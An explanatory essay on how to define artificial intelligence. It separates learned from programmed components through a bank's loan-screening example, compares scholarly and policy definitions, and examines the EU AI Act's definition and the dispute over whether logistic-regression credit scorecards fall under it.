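# Defining Artificial Intelligence and Separating the Risks of Learned Systems from Older Computing Risks

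## What separates a learned system from a programmed one

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people associate with intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or judging whether a borrower will repay. Experts have never agreed on a definition. Most systems called AI today get their behaviour from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, and no programmer writes the behaviour out. But some older AI systems ran entirely on hand-written rules, and every AI system also depends on ordinary software and hardware, which can fail as they do in any other computer system. Anyone who studies, builds or regulates AI therefore has to decide separately whether a system is AI and whether a risk comes from learning or is common to all computing.

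A bank, for example, can build its loan screening in three different ways. Staff can write rules for who gets a loan. Analysts can fit a statistical model, here a logistic regression, to the bank's past loans. Or an agent built on a language model can read each application's documents, query other systems and recommend a decision.

### A rule and a regression

Suppose a credit officer and a programmer agree to approve an application if the applicant earns at least 3,000 euros a month and has paid late at most once in the past two years, and to decline it otherwise. The programmer writes this rule as a line of code with two conditions. Anyone who can read that line can predict the decision on any new application. If the bank later finds 3,000 euros too strict, it can lower the threshold to 2,500 and know in advance that the change affects only people who earn between 2,500 and 3,000 euros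 and have at most one late payment in that period. This line of code is a programmed component, meaning a part of a system that follows rules people wrote explicitly.

Logistic regression is the lending industry's preferred technique, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). It starts from a formula with blanks in it:

z = b₀ + b₁ × income + b₂ × late payments

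probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The analysts collect records of past loans, each with the borrower's income, the number of late payments and the outcome. For any trial values of the three b's, the formula gives each loan a probability of default, p. A fitting program then scores those values by how probable they make the actual outcomes. It adds up the logarithm of p for each loan that defaulted and the logarithm of 1 − p for each loan that was repaid, and it adjusts the three b's until the total stops rising. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) uses it to fit a scorecard.

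Suppose the fit returns b₀ = −1.0, b₁ = −0.5 for each 1,000 euros of monthly income, and b₂ = 0.9. An applicant with 4,000 euros and one late payment gets z = −1.0 − 2.0 + 0.9 = −2.1, which gives a default probability of about 11%. The bank still has to choose a cut-off, which is programmed rather than learned. In this example, it declines anyone at 15% or above.

| Monthly income | Late payments | Hand-written rule | Fitted probability of default | Regression with cut-off |
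|---|---|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 1 | approve | 11% | approve |
| €3,000 | 1 | approve | 17% | decline |
| €2,500 | 0 | decline | 10% | approve |
| €8,000 | 2 | decline | 4% | approve |

The two versions give different results for three of these four people because the regression gives one late payment as much weight as 1,800 euros of monthly income (0.9 divided by 0.5, in thousands of euros). Nobody at the bank chose that ratio, and it is not written in the code. The code contains only the general formula, and would be the same if the loan history had been completely different. The result for each applicant depends on three numbers that came from the data. The regression is therefore a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour came from fitting parameters to data or reward.

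With only two inputs, a person can still work backwards to the rule. An applicant with no late payments needs an income of about 1,470 euros, and each late payment raises that by 1,800 euros. So a learned component need not be mysterious. It differs from a programmed one in where its behaviour came from, and the difference is clearest when somebody wants to change that behaviour.

Suppose the bank decides that the regression turns away too many applicants like the second one in the table. An analyst would look for the cause in the loan data, because there is no faulty line of code to find. Perhaps the loans date from a recession, or clerks recorded the bank's own processing delays as late payments. The data also leaves out everyone the bank refused, since the bank never saw whether they would have repaid. The analyst would then refit the regression, which may change all three numbers and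 therefore decisions about quite different applicants. Someone could overwrite 0.9 with 0.6 instead, but that number would then be programmed and would no longer reflect the data. The essay *Software 2.0* describes the same habit among people who build neural networks. When a network gets rare cases wrong, they add labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code.

Real scorecards use the data even earlier. Analysts often sort each input into bands and replace each band with the logarithm of a ratio, the band's share of all repaid loans divided by its share of all defaults. A band with 10% of the repaid loans and 30% of the defaults gets ln(1/3), or about −1.1. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (Poretschkin and Naeven, 2026) includes a scorecard in which a clean recent payment record adds 8 points and a single late payment takes away 13. An application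 with no income on record gets 2 points, while one with a monthly income of 6,000 gets none. A credit officer probably wouldn't write that as policy, but a fitting procedure can easily produce such an entry.

### The agent

The third version replaces the formula with a language model, which is a neural network that produces text. A neural network is also a formula with blanks, but a vastly larger one. Data pass through layers of connected nodes, and training adjusts the strength of each connection, called its weight, to reduce the network's mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose such a model to billions or trillions of examples and then refine it, partly by rewarding outputs they want. During training, the network finds its own features in the data. In the regression, a person chose income and late payments as the inputs and could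 say what each coefficient meant, but a credit officer could not identify any single weight in a language model as the one for late payments.

Developers turn the model into an agent by writing code that connects it to tools, such as a database or a web browser. Banks have begun to use agents. ING piloted one for mortgages in March 2026; it gathers and checks documents and moves cases between systems, and an employee makes the final decision, according to Computer Weekly's *ING increases use of AI in mortgage application process*. At Deutsche Bank, AI has cut some decisions on smaller corporate loans from weeks to minutes, the bank's technology chief said in Reuters' *AI cuts some Deutsche Bank corporate loan decisions to minutes*.

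Such an agent may contain many written rules, so it is easy to mistake for a programmed system. The Erste Bank prototype in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) extracts rules from the bank's lending policies and checks corporate applications against them. People wrote the policies, but a learned component reads and applies them. *Janus* (2026) includes prompts (written instructions to the model) from an experimental consumer-loan agent. One gives the model the role of underwriter and sets a limit of 5,000 euros on loans to individuals. A hand-written program would compare the requested amount with the limit and reject 5,001 euros every time. The agent's model instead receives the limit as an English sentence along with the application, and the result depends on the model's weights. A capable model will probably respect the limit in nearly every case, but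 the prompt doesn't guarantee it.

The same prompts also carry a much older risk, a confusion of units. The agent's first step records amounts in euro cents. In one condition, the experimenters left out the sentence about the limit, which was the only one in the underwriter's prompt that explained the unit. A model that read 400000 as euros would take the request to be a hundred times its actual size, although it also received the original application and might notice the mismatch.

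The bank can correct the agent by rewording the prompt, which is quick but somewhat unpredictable, or by training the model further, which it may be unable to do if it rents the model from another company. It can also add a line of code after the model that blocks any amount above 5,000, which puts the limit back in a programmed component. Most working systems combine learned and programmed components in this way. An AI model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture that uses them, and it is one part of an AI system, which also includes the prompts, tools, filters and permissions. The terms "learned" and "programmed" are therefore best applied to components.

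Learning also comes in degrees. Poretschkin and Naeven grade systems by how much data determine the way they turn inputs into outputs. At level 0, people fix everything in advance. At level 1, the system learns the numbers in a fixed formula from data, and at level 2 it also selects among options that people listed, such as which inputs to keep. At level 3 it learns the structure itself, as in a decision tree, and at level 4 it learns even the features it works with. Of the three loan screens, the rule is at level 0, the regression at level 1 and the agent at level 4, so the regression is in some ways closer to the rule than to the agent.

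### Words for what goes wrong

Engineers had a vocabulary for breakdowns long before machine learning became common, and most of it applies to learned systems too. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards institute, defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state of the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A vulnerability is a fault inside the system that allows something outside it to do damage.

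Suppose the bank's online form accepts a yearly income where the software expects a monthly one. The missing check is a fault. When someone enters a yearly income of 36,000, the stored value is an error, and when the bank lends based on that value, the system has failed. If applicants can exploit the missing check deliberately, the fault is also a vulnerability. The hand-written rule and the regression would both go wrong here. The agent may or may not detect that the figure is unusual.

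According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it breaches its specification, the statement of what it must do, or because the specification describes the intended function badly. The second kind of failure matters especially for learned components. A tester can check the hand-written rule against the lending policy line by line. For the regression, the closest thing to a specification is "predict defaults well", which no single decision can breach. If the estimate is sound, 83 of a hundred applicants with a 17% probability of default should repay, yet the bank will have declined them all with software that worked exactly as its builders intended. Whether that is a failure depends on what the bank wanted, which somebody has to write down separately.

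### Two lines that do not coincide

The first distinction is between AI and other software, and the second is between kinds of risk. A learning-specific risk exists because a component learned its behaviour, and would largely disappear if the component had been programmed by hand. A general computing risk would remain about as large if hand-written code did the same job. Amplified risks fall between the two and are older problems that learning makes more likely, more harmful or harder to repair. NIST's appendix on how AI differs from traditional software gives a single list of "new or increased" risks without separating these groups, so outdated training data appears alongside privacy and the cost of computing.

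Most AI today is learned, but AI can also be programmed, and some systems that learn from data are not classed as AI. The Credit Assistant, which American Express put into service in 1991, was an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge as written rules. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) presented it as part of a wider trend in the AI industry. The system advised analysts on risky accounts, with recommendations ranging from another look in a few weeks to cancelling the card, and it kept collection practices within each state's law. Separate risk models, described as statistical rather than as AI, selected the accounts for review. If someone had entered Minnesota's collection rules under Maine, an ordinary programming mistake would have caused an AI system to break the law. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition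 of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) still count expert systems as AI but exclude some simple predictors that learn from data.

Modern AI products can also break in the same ways as ordinary software. *When Agents Fail* (2026) classifies bugs in language-model agents, using developers' questions on Stack Overflow and code fixes on GitHub. The causes it lists include conflicts between software libraries, wrong versions, and libraries the developer had not installed. If a library update stops the loan agent from starting, the bank's AI product is out of service because of a kind of fault that programmers in the 1990s would have recognised.

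A learned system may also fall outside the legal definition of AI. Poretschkin and Naeven explain that it is disputed whether a logistic-regression scorecard is AI under European law. Either way, someone who slips false repayment records into the bank's loan history can shift the scorecard's coefficients at the next refit, but those records would not change the hand-written rule.

Engineers need the second line as soon as something breaks, to know whether to examine the code or the data. Security teams need it because a flaw in a software library usually has a patch, while NIST found that the guidance available before its framework did not fully cover attacks on the learned part. It also matters to funders deciding what research to support. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, says that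 many recent AI incidents were preventable with existing methods and concludes that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. Legislators need the first line to decide whom a law binds, and the second to decide what it should require.

Courts face this question last and have the least room to leave it open. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) discusses the AlienChat case in China, in which a court convicted the developers of a chat application of producing obscene material. The judges had to decide whether the fault lay in the underlying model or in what the developers had built around it. They held the developers at fault because components outside the model had led it to produce the obscene output.

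## Choosing a definition of artificial intelligence

A journal editor needs a definition of AI to decide which papers belong to the field. A laboratory needs one to judge whether its machines are becoming more intelligent, and a legislature needs one to tell companies which systems a law covers. The editor can tolerate a vague definition, but a company may be fined if it misjudges whether the law covers its system.

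*On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) points out that the choice of definition also guides research. It separates dictionary definitions, which record how people use a word, from working definitions, which state what a researcher is trying to build. The dictionary definition of AI is whatever AI researchers have been doing, which is adequate for a dictionary editor but doesn't give researchers a goal.

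Stone (2020), replying to Wang in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, prefers a "big tent" definition for the field as a whole. It covers technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, even though these technologies usually work quite differently. The phrase "inspired by" is too vague for a court to enforce, but it is adequate for describing a research field.

### Likeness to people

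The term "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The proposal started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, reads this as a definition of AI by what researchers should attempt. Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, defined AI more simply in 1968 as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them.

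Minsky's definition is easy to grasp but over-inclusive. Judging a loan application takes intelligence when a credit officer does it, so all three of the bank's loan screens qualify, including the rule with two conditions. A pocket calculator also qualifies, since long division takes intelligence when a person does it, but as Wang notes, most people would not call a program for arithmetic intelligent.

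Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 is much stricter. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Turing himself gave the best counterexample, a machine that fails because it thinks very differently from a person. Wang adds that an intelligent extraterrestrial would fail too. Turing held that passing was enough to show thinking, but that failing did not rule it out. The popular reading of the test as a definition leaves out that qualification.

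These versions differ in how much of a person the machine has to match. Wang describes any agent by the inputs it receives, the internal states it passes through and the actions it takes. A simulation of the brain has to match a person in all three. Turing's machine has to match only the inputs and actions, and a problem-solving program only has to give a similar answer to a similar problem. This last requirement would count more ordinary software as artificial intelligence than the other two.

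### Why successful techniques lose the name

Some people try to exclude ordinary software by reserving "AI" for problems that only human minds can solve. Under this definition, a program stops being AI once it solves such a problem, because human minds are no longer the only things that can solve it. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) quotes John McCarthy, who also co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, as complaining, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore." Rapaport credits Bertram Raphael with a similar observation, that AI is a collective name for problems nobody yet knows how to solve properly by computer.

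This habit makes progress hard to measure, because each success changes what counts as AI. In law it would be worse, since a system would escape regulation at about the time it worked well enough for many people to use it. Krafft and colleagues report, for example, that city government employees did not class automated licence plate readers as AI, although the readers depend on software that recognises characters in images.

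Salespeople instead tend to use the word too broadly. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) complains that people now apply it to virtually any system that uses an algorithm or automates a complex task. Either way, people learn little from the label about how a system works.

### Agents that do the right thing

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* defines AI without comparing machines with people. It describes AI as the study and construction of agents that "do the right thing", as determined by the objective people give them. An agent is anything that receives information from its surroundings and acts on it. The definition therefore covers a chess program that plays unlike any human, as well as machines that outperform people.

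Wood and colleagues object that a toaster also does the right thing when it toasts bread properly. A defender could reply that a toaster is an agent only in a trivial sense, because it senses almost nothing and has almost no choice of action. That seems fair, but it makes intelligence a matter of degree without setting a threshold. The bank's hand-written rule raises the same difficulty, since it carries out the bank's lending policy perfectly.

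Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to measure the degree. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action.
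- μ is an environment, such as a game. Given the same history, it sets the probability of each next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine".
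- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π), a capital upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose a simple game takes 10 bits to describe and a complicated one takes 20. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/1,048,576. An agent that scores 0.9 in the simple game and 0 in the complicated one gets a weighted total of about 0.00088, while a specialist that scores 0 in the simple game and 1 in the complicated one gets about 0.00000095. This is why Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a very low score. They rank it below a basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program can learn simple patterns in almost any environment.

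The weights apply Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Legg and Hutter want a measure that rewards agents for expecting the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance but rejects this use of Occam's razor. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), this weighting lets environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex.

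No program can compute the score exactly. To establish K, it would have to rule out every shorter program, but no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to build a practical test from it.

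Legg and Hutter accept this because they wanted a definition, not a test. They compare defining intelligence with defining randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could build a regular sequence that passes them all. Similarly, if intelligence were defined as a benchmark score, someone could build a system that scores well without being intelligent.

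An inspector could settle for an estimate from a sample of environments, but would still have to choose a reference machine. Changing the machine alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, but 100 extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2^100. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) choose a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows one particular policy and gives no further reward once it deviates. With a suitable machine of this kind, any computable policy can come arbitrarily close to the top score, however badly it does in other environments. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the top score on one machine, can come close to the bottom on another. These machines are contrived, but Leike and Hutter know of no accepted way to pick out a natural one.

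Even an agreed score would not help the inspector much, because the formula has no cut-off above which a system counts as AI. The bank's regression would score very low because it does only one job, so a law that defined AI by universal intelligence could exempt a system used to decide who gets a loan.

### Adaptation under pressure

Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources, and treats a fixed ability, however impressive, as its opposite. An intelligent system in this sense has limited processing power, must respond in real time and must accept tasks nobody prepared it for. It therefore can't rely on a ready-made procedure to find the right answer and has to use past experience as best it can.

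Wang's definition covers people, animals and perhaps extraterrestrials, and it excludes sorting programs and calculators. It also explains why Wang objects to Legg and Hutter, whose ideal agent has unlimited computing power. Wang doesn't regard trying every possibility and picking the best as intelligent, while Legg and Hutter think the definition shouldn't include resource limits.

But Wang's definition also excludes much of what people now call AI. Wang contrasts adaptation with the usual practice in machine learning, where developers train a model and then use it as a fixed procedure. The bank's regression stays fixed in this way between refits. The loan agent is harder to classify, because its language model can use new information in the documents it receives even if its weights stay fixed. Wang's distinction therefore differs from the one between learned and programmed components, because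 it depends on whether a system keeps learning after its release.

Stone objects that the definition is not exact enough, since readers need more than two pages of explanation to understand "insufficient knowledge and resources". Rapaport points out that Wang defines "intelligence" but not "artificial", and would define AI as computational cognition, the study of how much of cognition computers can carry out. For Wang, a system that adjusts sensibly to its experience has adapted even if the future differs from that experience and the adjustment makes things worse. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) instead suggests giving more weight to success at tasks, which is closer to how people judge animals and human experts.

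### Lists of techniques

A simpler approach is to list the methods that count as AI. No single author proposed this. Wang describes it as the usual practice in the wider computing world, where the list has at different times included theorem proving, expert systems, neural networks, data mining and deep learning. An inspector can check a system against the list fairly easily by asking the bank's engineers which methods they used.

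A list of techniques must include statistical methods to cover a bank's scorecard built with logistic regression, but it then also covers a trend line that a shop owner fits to last year's sales. Lists also go out of date, so one written when expert systems were popular might not have mentioned the kind of neural network behind today's language models. According to Sun and colleagues, ISO 704, an international standard on terminology, treats a list of instances as an inadequate definition. Under the standard, a definition should give the broader category to which a thing belongs and the features that distinguish it from related things.

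### What researchers and officials choose

Krafft and colleagues compared the definitions that AI researchers prefer with those in policy documents. In 2019 they ran two surveys of AI researchers, one of 98 people and one of 86. They sorted definitions using a scheme from Russell and Norvig's textbook, according to whether the definition concerns thinking or behaviour, and whether the standard is human performance or an ideal such as achieving a goal.

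In the first survey, researchers largely agreed on which of six technologies were AI, although they weren't given a definition. Most counted the voice assistant Siri (93%), licence plate readers (80%) and software that compares police booking photos (74%) as AI, while few counted an infrared camera (11%) and none counted binoculars. They were divided only on the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, which 60% classed as AI. This suggests that experts can agree on most cases without a shared definition.

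Eighteen of these researchers also wrote their own definitions, and about 13 of them (72%) used an ideal standard. The sample is small, and the two coders initially agreed on only 56% of the classifications. The second survey is better evidence because its respondents were asked directly. Of these researchers, 65% preferred an example definition based on an ideal, and 66% chose an ideal standard as the most important feature of AI.

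To study policy definitions, the team took 40 English-language documents from an inventory of AI guidelines. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. The word "human" appeared in 62% of the policy definitions and 28% of the researchers' own. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Krafft and colleagues worried that comparisons with people would draw attention to hypothetical machines and away from systems already in use. That worry is partly out of date, because language models now do a lot of work that only people could do in 2019. But a policymaker who pictures a humanlike machine could still overlook a licence plate reader. The documents are also an imperfect guide to what lawmakers think, because some came from companies and campaign groups rather than governments.

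Official definitions have since moved towards the researchers' view. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, kept 37, and also reviewed more than 80 policy, standards and technical documents. They trace most official definitions to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and through it to Russell and Norvig's textbook. In 2019 an OECD expert group adapted the textbook's description of an agent that perceives, reasons and acts. The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 drew on that work in 2022, and NIST adapted its definition from both in 2023. The OECD then revised its wording, partly to fit the law the European Union was drafting, while the EU moved its text closer to the OECD's.

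So agreement among several official definitions is not independent confirmation, and a weakness in their shared source can spread to all of them. The OECD's 2019 account described an AI system as having sensors, a logic, and actuators, which act on the world. Sun and colleagues observe that on a strict reading, a credit-scoring program would not be an AI system, because bank staff carry out its decisions. The OECD avoided this by allowing people to serve as sensors and actuators. In 2019, the OECD used "model" to mean a representation of the system's surroundings. By 2024, the term meant a core component that turns inputs into outputs, because some modern systems contain no such representation.

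The OECD's 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Read literally, that includes the bank's hand-written rule. The 2024 version requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs, so which systems it covers depends largely on what "infer" means.

### Dropping the word

Wood and colleagues would avoid most of these disputes by naming the system in question. They base their argument on a survey of military uses. Software that guides one aircraft to refuel another raises mostly technical questions, such as whether it works and keeps clear of civilian planes. A chatbot that drafts reports may invent facts. GAMECHANGER, a tool the US Department of Defense uses to search its own policies, avoids much of that problem because it mainly finds documents and writes little text. An objection to one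 of these systems may not apply to another, so Wood and colleagues want people to debate and regulate particular systems and uses. Stone similarly favours separate policies for each sector.

This is good advice for anyone assessing a particular harm. Someone can check the claim that a bank's regression penalises a single late payment too heavily, but not the claim that "AI is unfair to borrowers". But a law that named only existing systems would not cover new ones, and an official who has to apply a law on AI still needs to know what it covers. Researchers also need general terms for problems that different systems share. Wood and colleagues themselves make a claim about a whole class of systems when they warn that tampered training data could compromise virtually all large language models.

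They take their definition of AI from the philosopher Luciano Floridi. It requires a system to learn from data and improve its own behaviour. Read strictly, it excludes classical AI built on hand-written rules, which they elsewhere count as a kind of AI. For many shared risks, "learned component" is a more precise general term than "AI" because it names the feature that causes the risk.

### Judging a definition

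Wang takes four criteria for a working definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. The definition should be close to common usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be simple. These criteria can conflict, and Wang accepts that researchers will weigh them differently. Fruitfulness matters most to a laboratory, so the universal intelligence formula can be valuable there even though nobody can compute it.

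Sun and colleagues say that a legal definition should also let a non-specialist decide from the text alone whether a system falls within it, and that each element should correspond to something an authority can observe or find in documents. The text should describe what systems do rather than the methods they use, so that it still applies when the technology changes. It should cover only what the legislature means to govern. Krafft and colleagues add that it should include systems already in use as well as future ones.

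| Definition | Which loan screens count | Sharp boundary? | Survives new techniques? | Can an inspector apply it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that takes intelligence when people do it | All three | No | Yes, if success does not remove the label | Only by judgement |
| Passing Turing's test | At most the agent | Fairly | Yes | Yes, but it misses most systems |
| Doing the right thing | All three | No | Yes | Only with an added threshold |
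| Universal intelligence | None clearly; it gives scores | No cut-off | Yes | No |
| Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Perhaps the agent | Disputed | Yes | With difficulty |
| List of techniques | Depends on the list | Mostly | No | Yes |

None of the six definitions meets every need of a law. The OECD's is a compromise that combines the idea of a goal-directed agent with outputs an inspector can look for, such as predictions and decisions. It is broad as a result, and Sun and colleagues advise using the definition only for the outer boundary and leaving finer classifications to secondary rules, which officials can revise without amending the law.

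## Deciding whether a given system is AI under the law

The EU's AI Act applies only to systems that meet the definition in its Article 3(1), so a bank must check its system against that definition to determine whether the Act gives it any duties. The wording closely follows the OECD's. Under the definition, an AI system runs on machines, has some autonomy, may adapt after release and, for some objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The Act does not list such systems, and the European Commission considers a complete list impossible. The Commission published guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them that July, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the definition authoritatively.

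### The seven elements

The Commission splits the definition into seven elements. A system doesn't need to show all of them all the time, because some may appear only during development and others only during use.

Any system that runs on a computer counts as machine-based. It must also be autonomous, but the threshold is low. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, describes autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and the Commission takes this to exclude only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that assesses loan applications is autonomous enough if it produces the result itself, even if a clerk types in every application. Shrishak (2025), in *EU's AI Act*, complains that the Commission's guidelines leave open whether "varying levels" of autonomy include none at all. The passage on manual operation seems to answer that, since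 it excludes systems with no independence.

Adaptiveness means a system keeps learning while in use. It is optional, because Article 3(1) refers to systems that "may" adapt. A regression model that stays the same between refits can therefore still count as AI.

The objective can be explicit, like the total that the regression's fitting program maximises, or implicit in the training data. The objective differs from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. The regression's objective is to predict defaults accurately, while its intended purpose is to screen this bank's borrowers.

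Outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The Commission accepts that ordinary software also makes predictions and recommendations, so this element does little to distinguish AI from other software. The last element, influence on a physical or virtual environment, also does little to distinguish them. The Commission counts data flows as a virtual environment, so a new entry in the bank's database probably meets this requirement.

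| Element | Hand-written rule | Regression | Loan agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapts in use (optional) | No | No | Only if it keeps learning |
| Has an objective | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Infers how to generate outputs | No | Disputed | Yes |
| Produces a listed output | Decision | Prediction, then decision | Recommendation |
| Can influence an environment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

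Only inference separates the three systems.

### What "infers" has to mean

The international standard ISO/IEC 22989 defines inference as reasoning from known premises, which can be facts or rules, to conclusions. By that definition, even a program applying the hand-written rule makes an inference. The applicant earns 2,500 euros and the rule requires 3,000, so the program declines the application.

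The Commission sees no conflict between this standard and the Act, but it emphasizes inferring *how* to generate outputs, which it links to the phase when people build the system. A fitting program determined how the regression should turn income and late payments into a probability, while the credit officer and the programmer devised the hand-written rule themselves. Recital 12 excludes that rule more directly, because it leaves out systems that automatically execute "rules defined solely by natural persons".

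Recital 12 counts both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques, so the legal definition does not simply separate learned components from programmed ones. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, experts encode facts and rules, and a program reasons from them. The Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis, language programs built on grammar, and methods of search and optimisation. Such expert systems do most of their reasoning during use rather than while they are being built. The expert system that advised American Express's analysts on risky accounts would be AI under this part of the recital.

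The difference between an expert system and an excluded set of rules must then be in what the program does with the rules. Suppose the bank adds three more rules: a self-employed applicant with less than two years of accounts has unverified income, anyone with unverified income needs a guarantor, and a guarantor must earn at least 4,000 euros a month. An inference engine, a general program for chaining rules together, could derive that a newly self-employed applicant needs a guarantor who earns at least 4,000 euros a month, although nobody wrote that as a single rule.

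A programmer could write a bank's loan-screening rules for an inference engine or as nested conditions, and every applicant would get the same decision either way. The version with the engine looks like an expert system, while the nested conditions look like ordinary software. The Commission offers no test for telling them apart beyond examining each system's architecture and functions. A bank could therefore move its loan screen across the legal boundary by reorganising the code.

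### Four exclusions

The Commission places four groups of systems outside the definition, although it accepts that some of them can infer in a narrow way.

- **Mathematical optimisation** covers systems that speed up or approximate established methods of calculation. In weather forecasting, a machine learning model can approximate the behaviour of clouds inside a physics-based simulation. Another example is a satellite network that predicts traffic in order to allocate bandwidth.
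- **Basic data processing** follows fixed instructions. Examples are a database query for everyone who bought a product last month, an ordinary spreadsheet, and a dashboard that shows sales by region without recommending anything.
- **Classical heuristics** are rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer. The example is a chess program that uses minimax, which means that it looks ahead through possible moves on the assumption that each side picks its best one, and scores the positions it reaches with a formula.
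- **Simple prediction** covers forecasts such as using last week's average temperature for tomorrow, or the average time that past support requests took for the next one.

These exclusions fit badly with the list of AI techniques. Minimax is a search method, and search methods are on that list. The Commission points out that the chess program needs no prior learning from data, but neither does an expert system. The Commission also gives early medical expert systems as a prominent example of AI, but later mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how they differ.

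Two of the reasons for exclusion are also weak. One is the Commission's suggestion that long-established use can indicate that a system does no more than basic data processing. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, calls this reasoning bizarre, and it is hard to defend. An inspector cannot tell from a technique's age whether it infers. Engineers built neural networks in the 1950s, and expert systems are decades old, yet both count as AI, while the cloud model may use quite recent machine learning and is excluded. The criterion gives legal form to a habit John McCarthy complained about, which is that people stop calling a technique AI once it works. In the Commission's defence, it treats age only as an indication, and people usually know the weaknesses of familiar methods better.

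The other doubtful reason is performance. The simple prediction exclusion covers any system whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if it technically uses machine learning. The Commission's examples are mostly averages. If 8% of the bank's past borrowers defaulted, an average would give every new applicant an 8% risk of default, and with a cut-off of 15% the bank would approve them all. The regression gave the four applicants in the earlier table risks from 4% to 17%, so it clearly does more than take an average.

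If logistic regression counted as a basic statistical learning rule, a neural network that predicted defaults no better than a regression would also fall outside the definition. It would become AI if its developers improved it, so the Act would cover the better credit models and exempt the worse ones, which can't be what the legislature intended.

### The dispute over logistic regression

Banks care about this because the Act treats AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The duties for such systems start in December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). If a regression scorecard isn't AI, those duties don't apply to it.

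The dispute is over one sentence in the guidelines, which excludes systems that improve, accelerate or approximate established optimisation methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods". This could mean either that regression itself is excluded or that regression is only an example of a method that an excluded system speeds up. The heading refers to systems for improving mathematical optimisation, which supports the second, narrower reading. The next sentence supports the first reading, and so the banks, because it describes "those models" as able to infer but not as going beyond basic data processing. Neither reading quite matches the technical facts, because logistic regression is a statistical model, and optimisation is only the way a program fits it.

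The financial industry began making its case before the Act was final. After the political agreement of December 2023, seven trade associations issued the European Banking Federation's *Understanding Credit Scoring*. They argued that traditional scoring follows predetermined rules, has little autonomy and is transparent. They also asked for a recital under which the Act would cover techniques such as regression and decision trees only when they were combined with machine learning. Recital 12 as adopted contains no such provision.

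These arguments don't fit the definition well. People choose a regression's formula in advance, but nobody chose the weight of 0.9 that the example bank's regression gives to a late payment. The definition requires little autonomy, and adaptation is optional. Transparency is an advantage of regression, but Article 3(1) doesn't require a system to be opaque.

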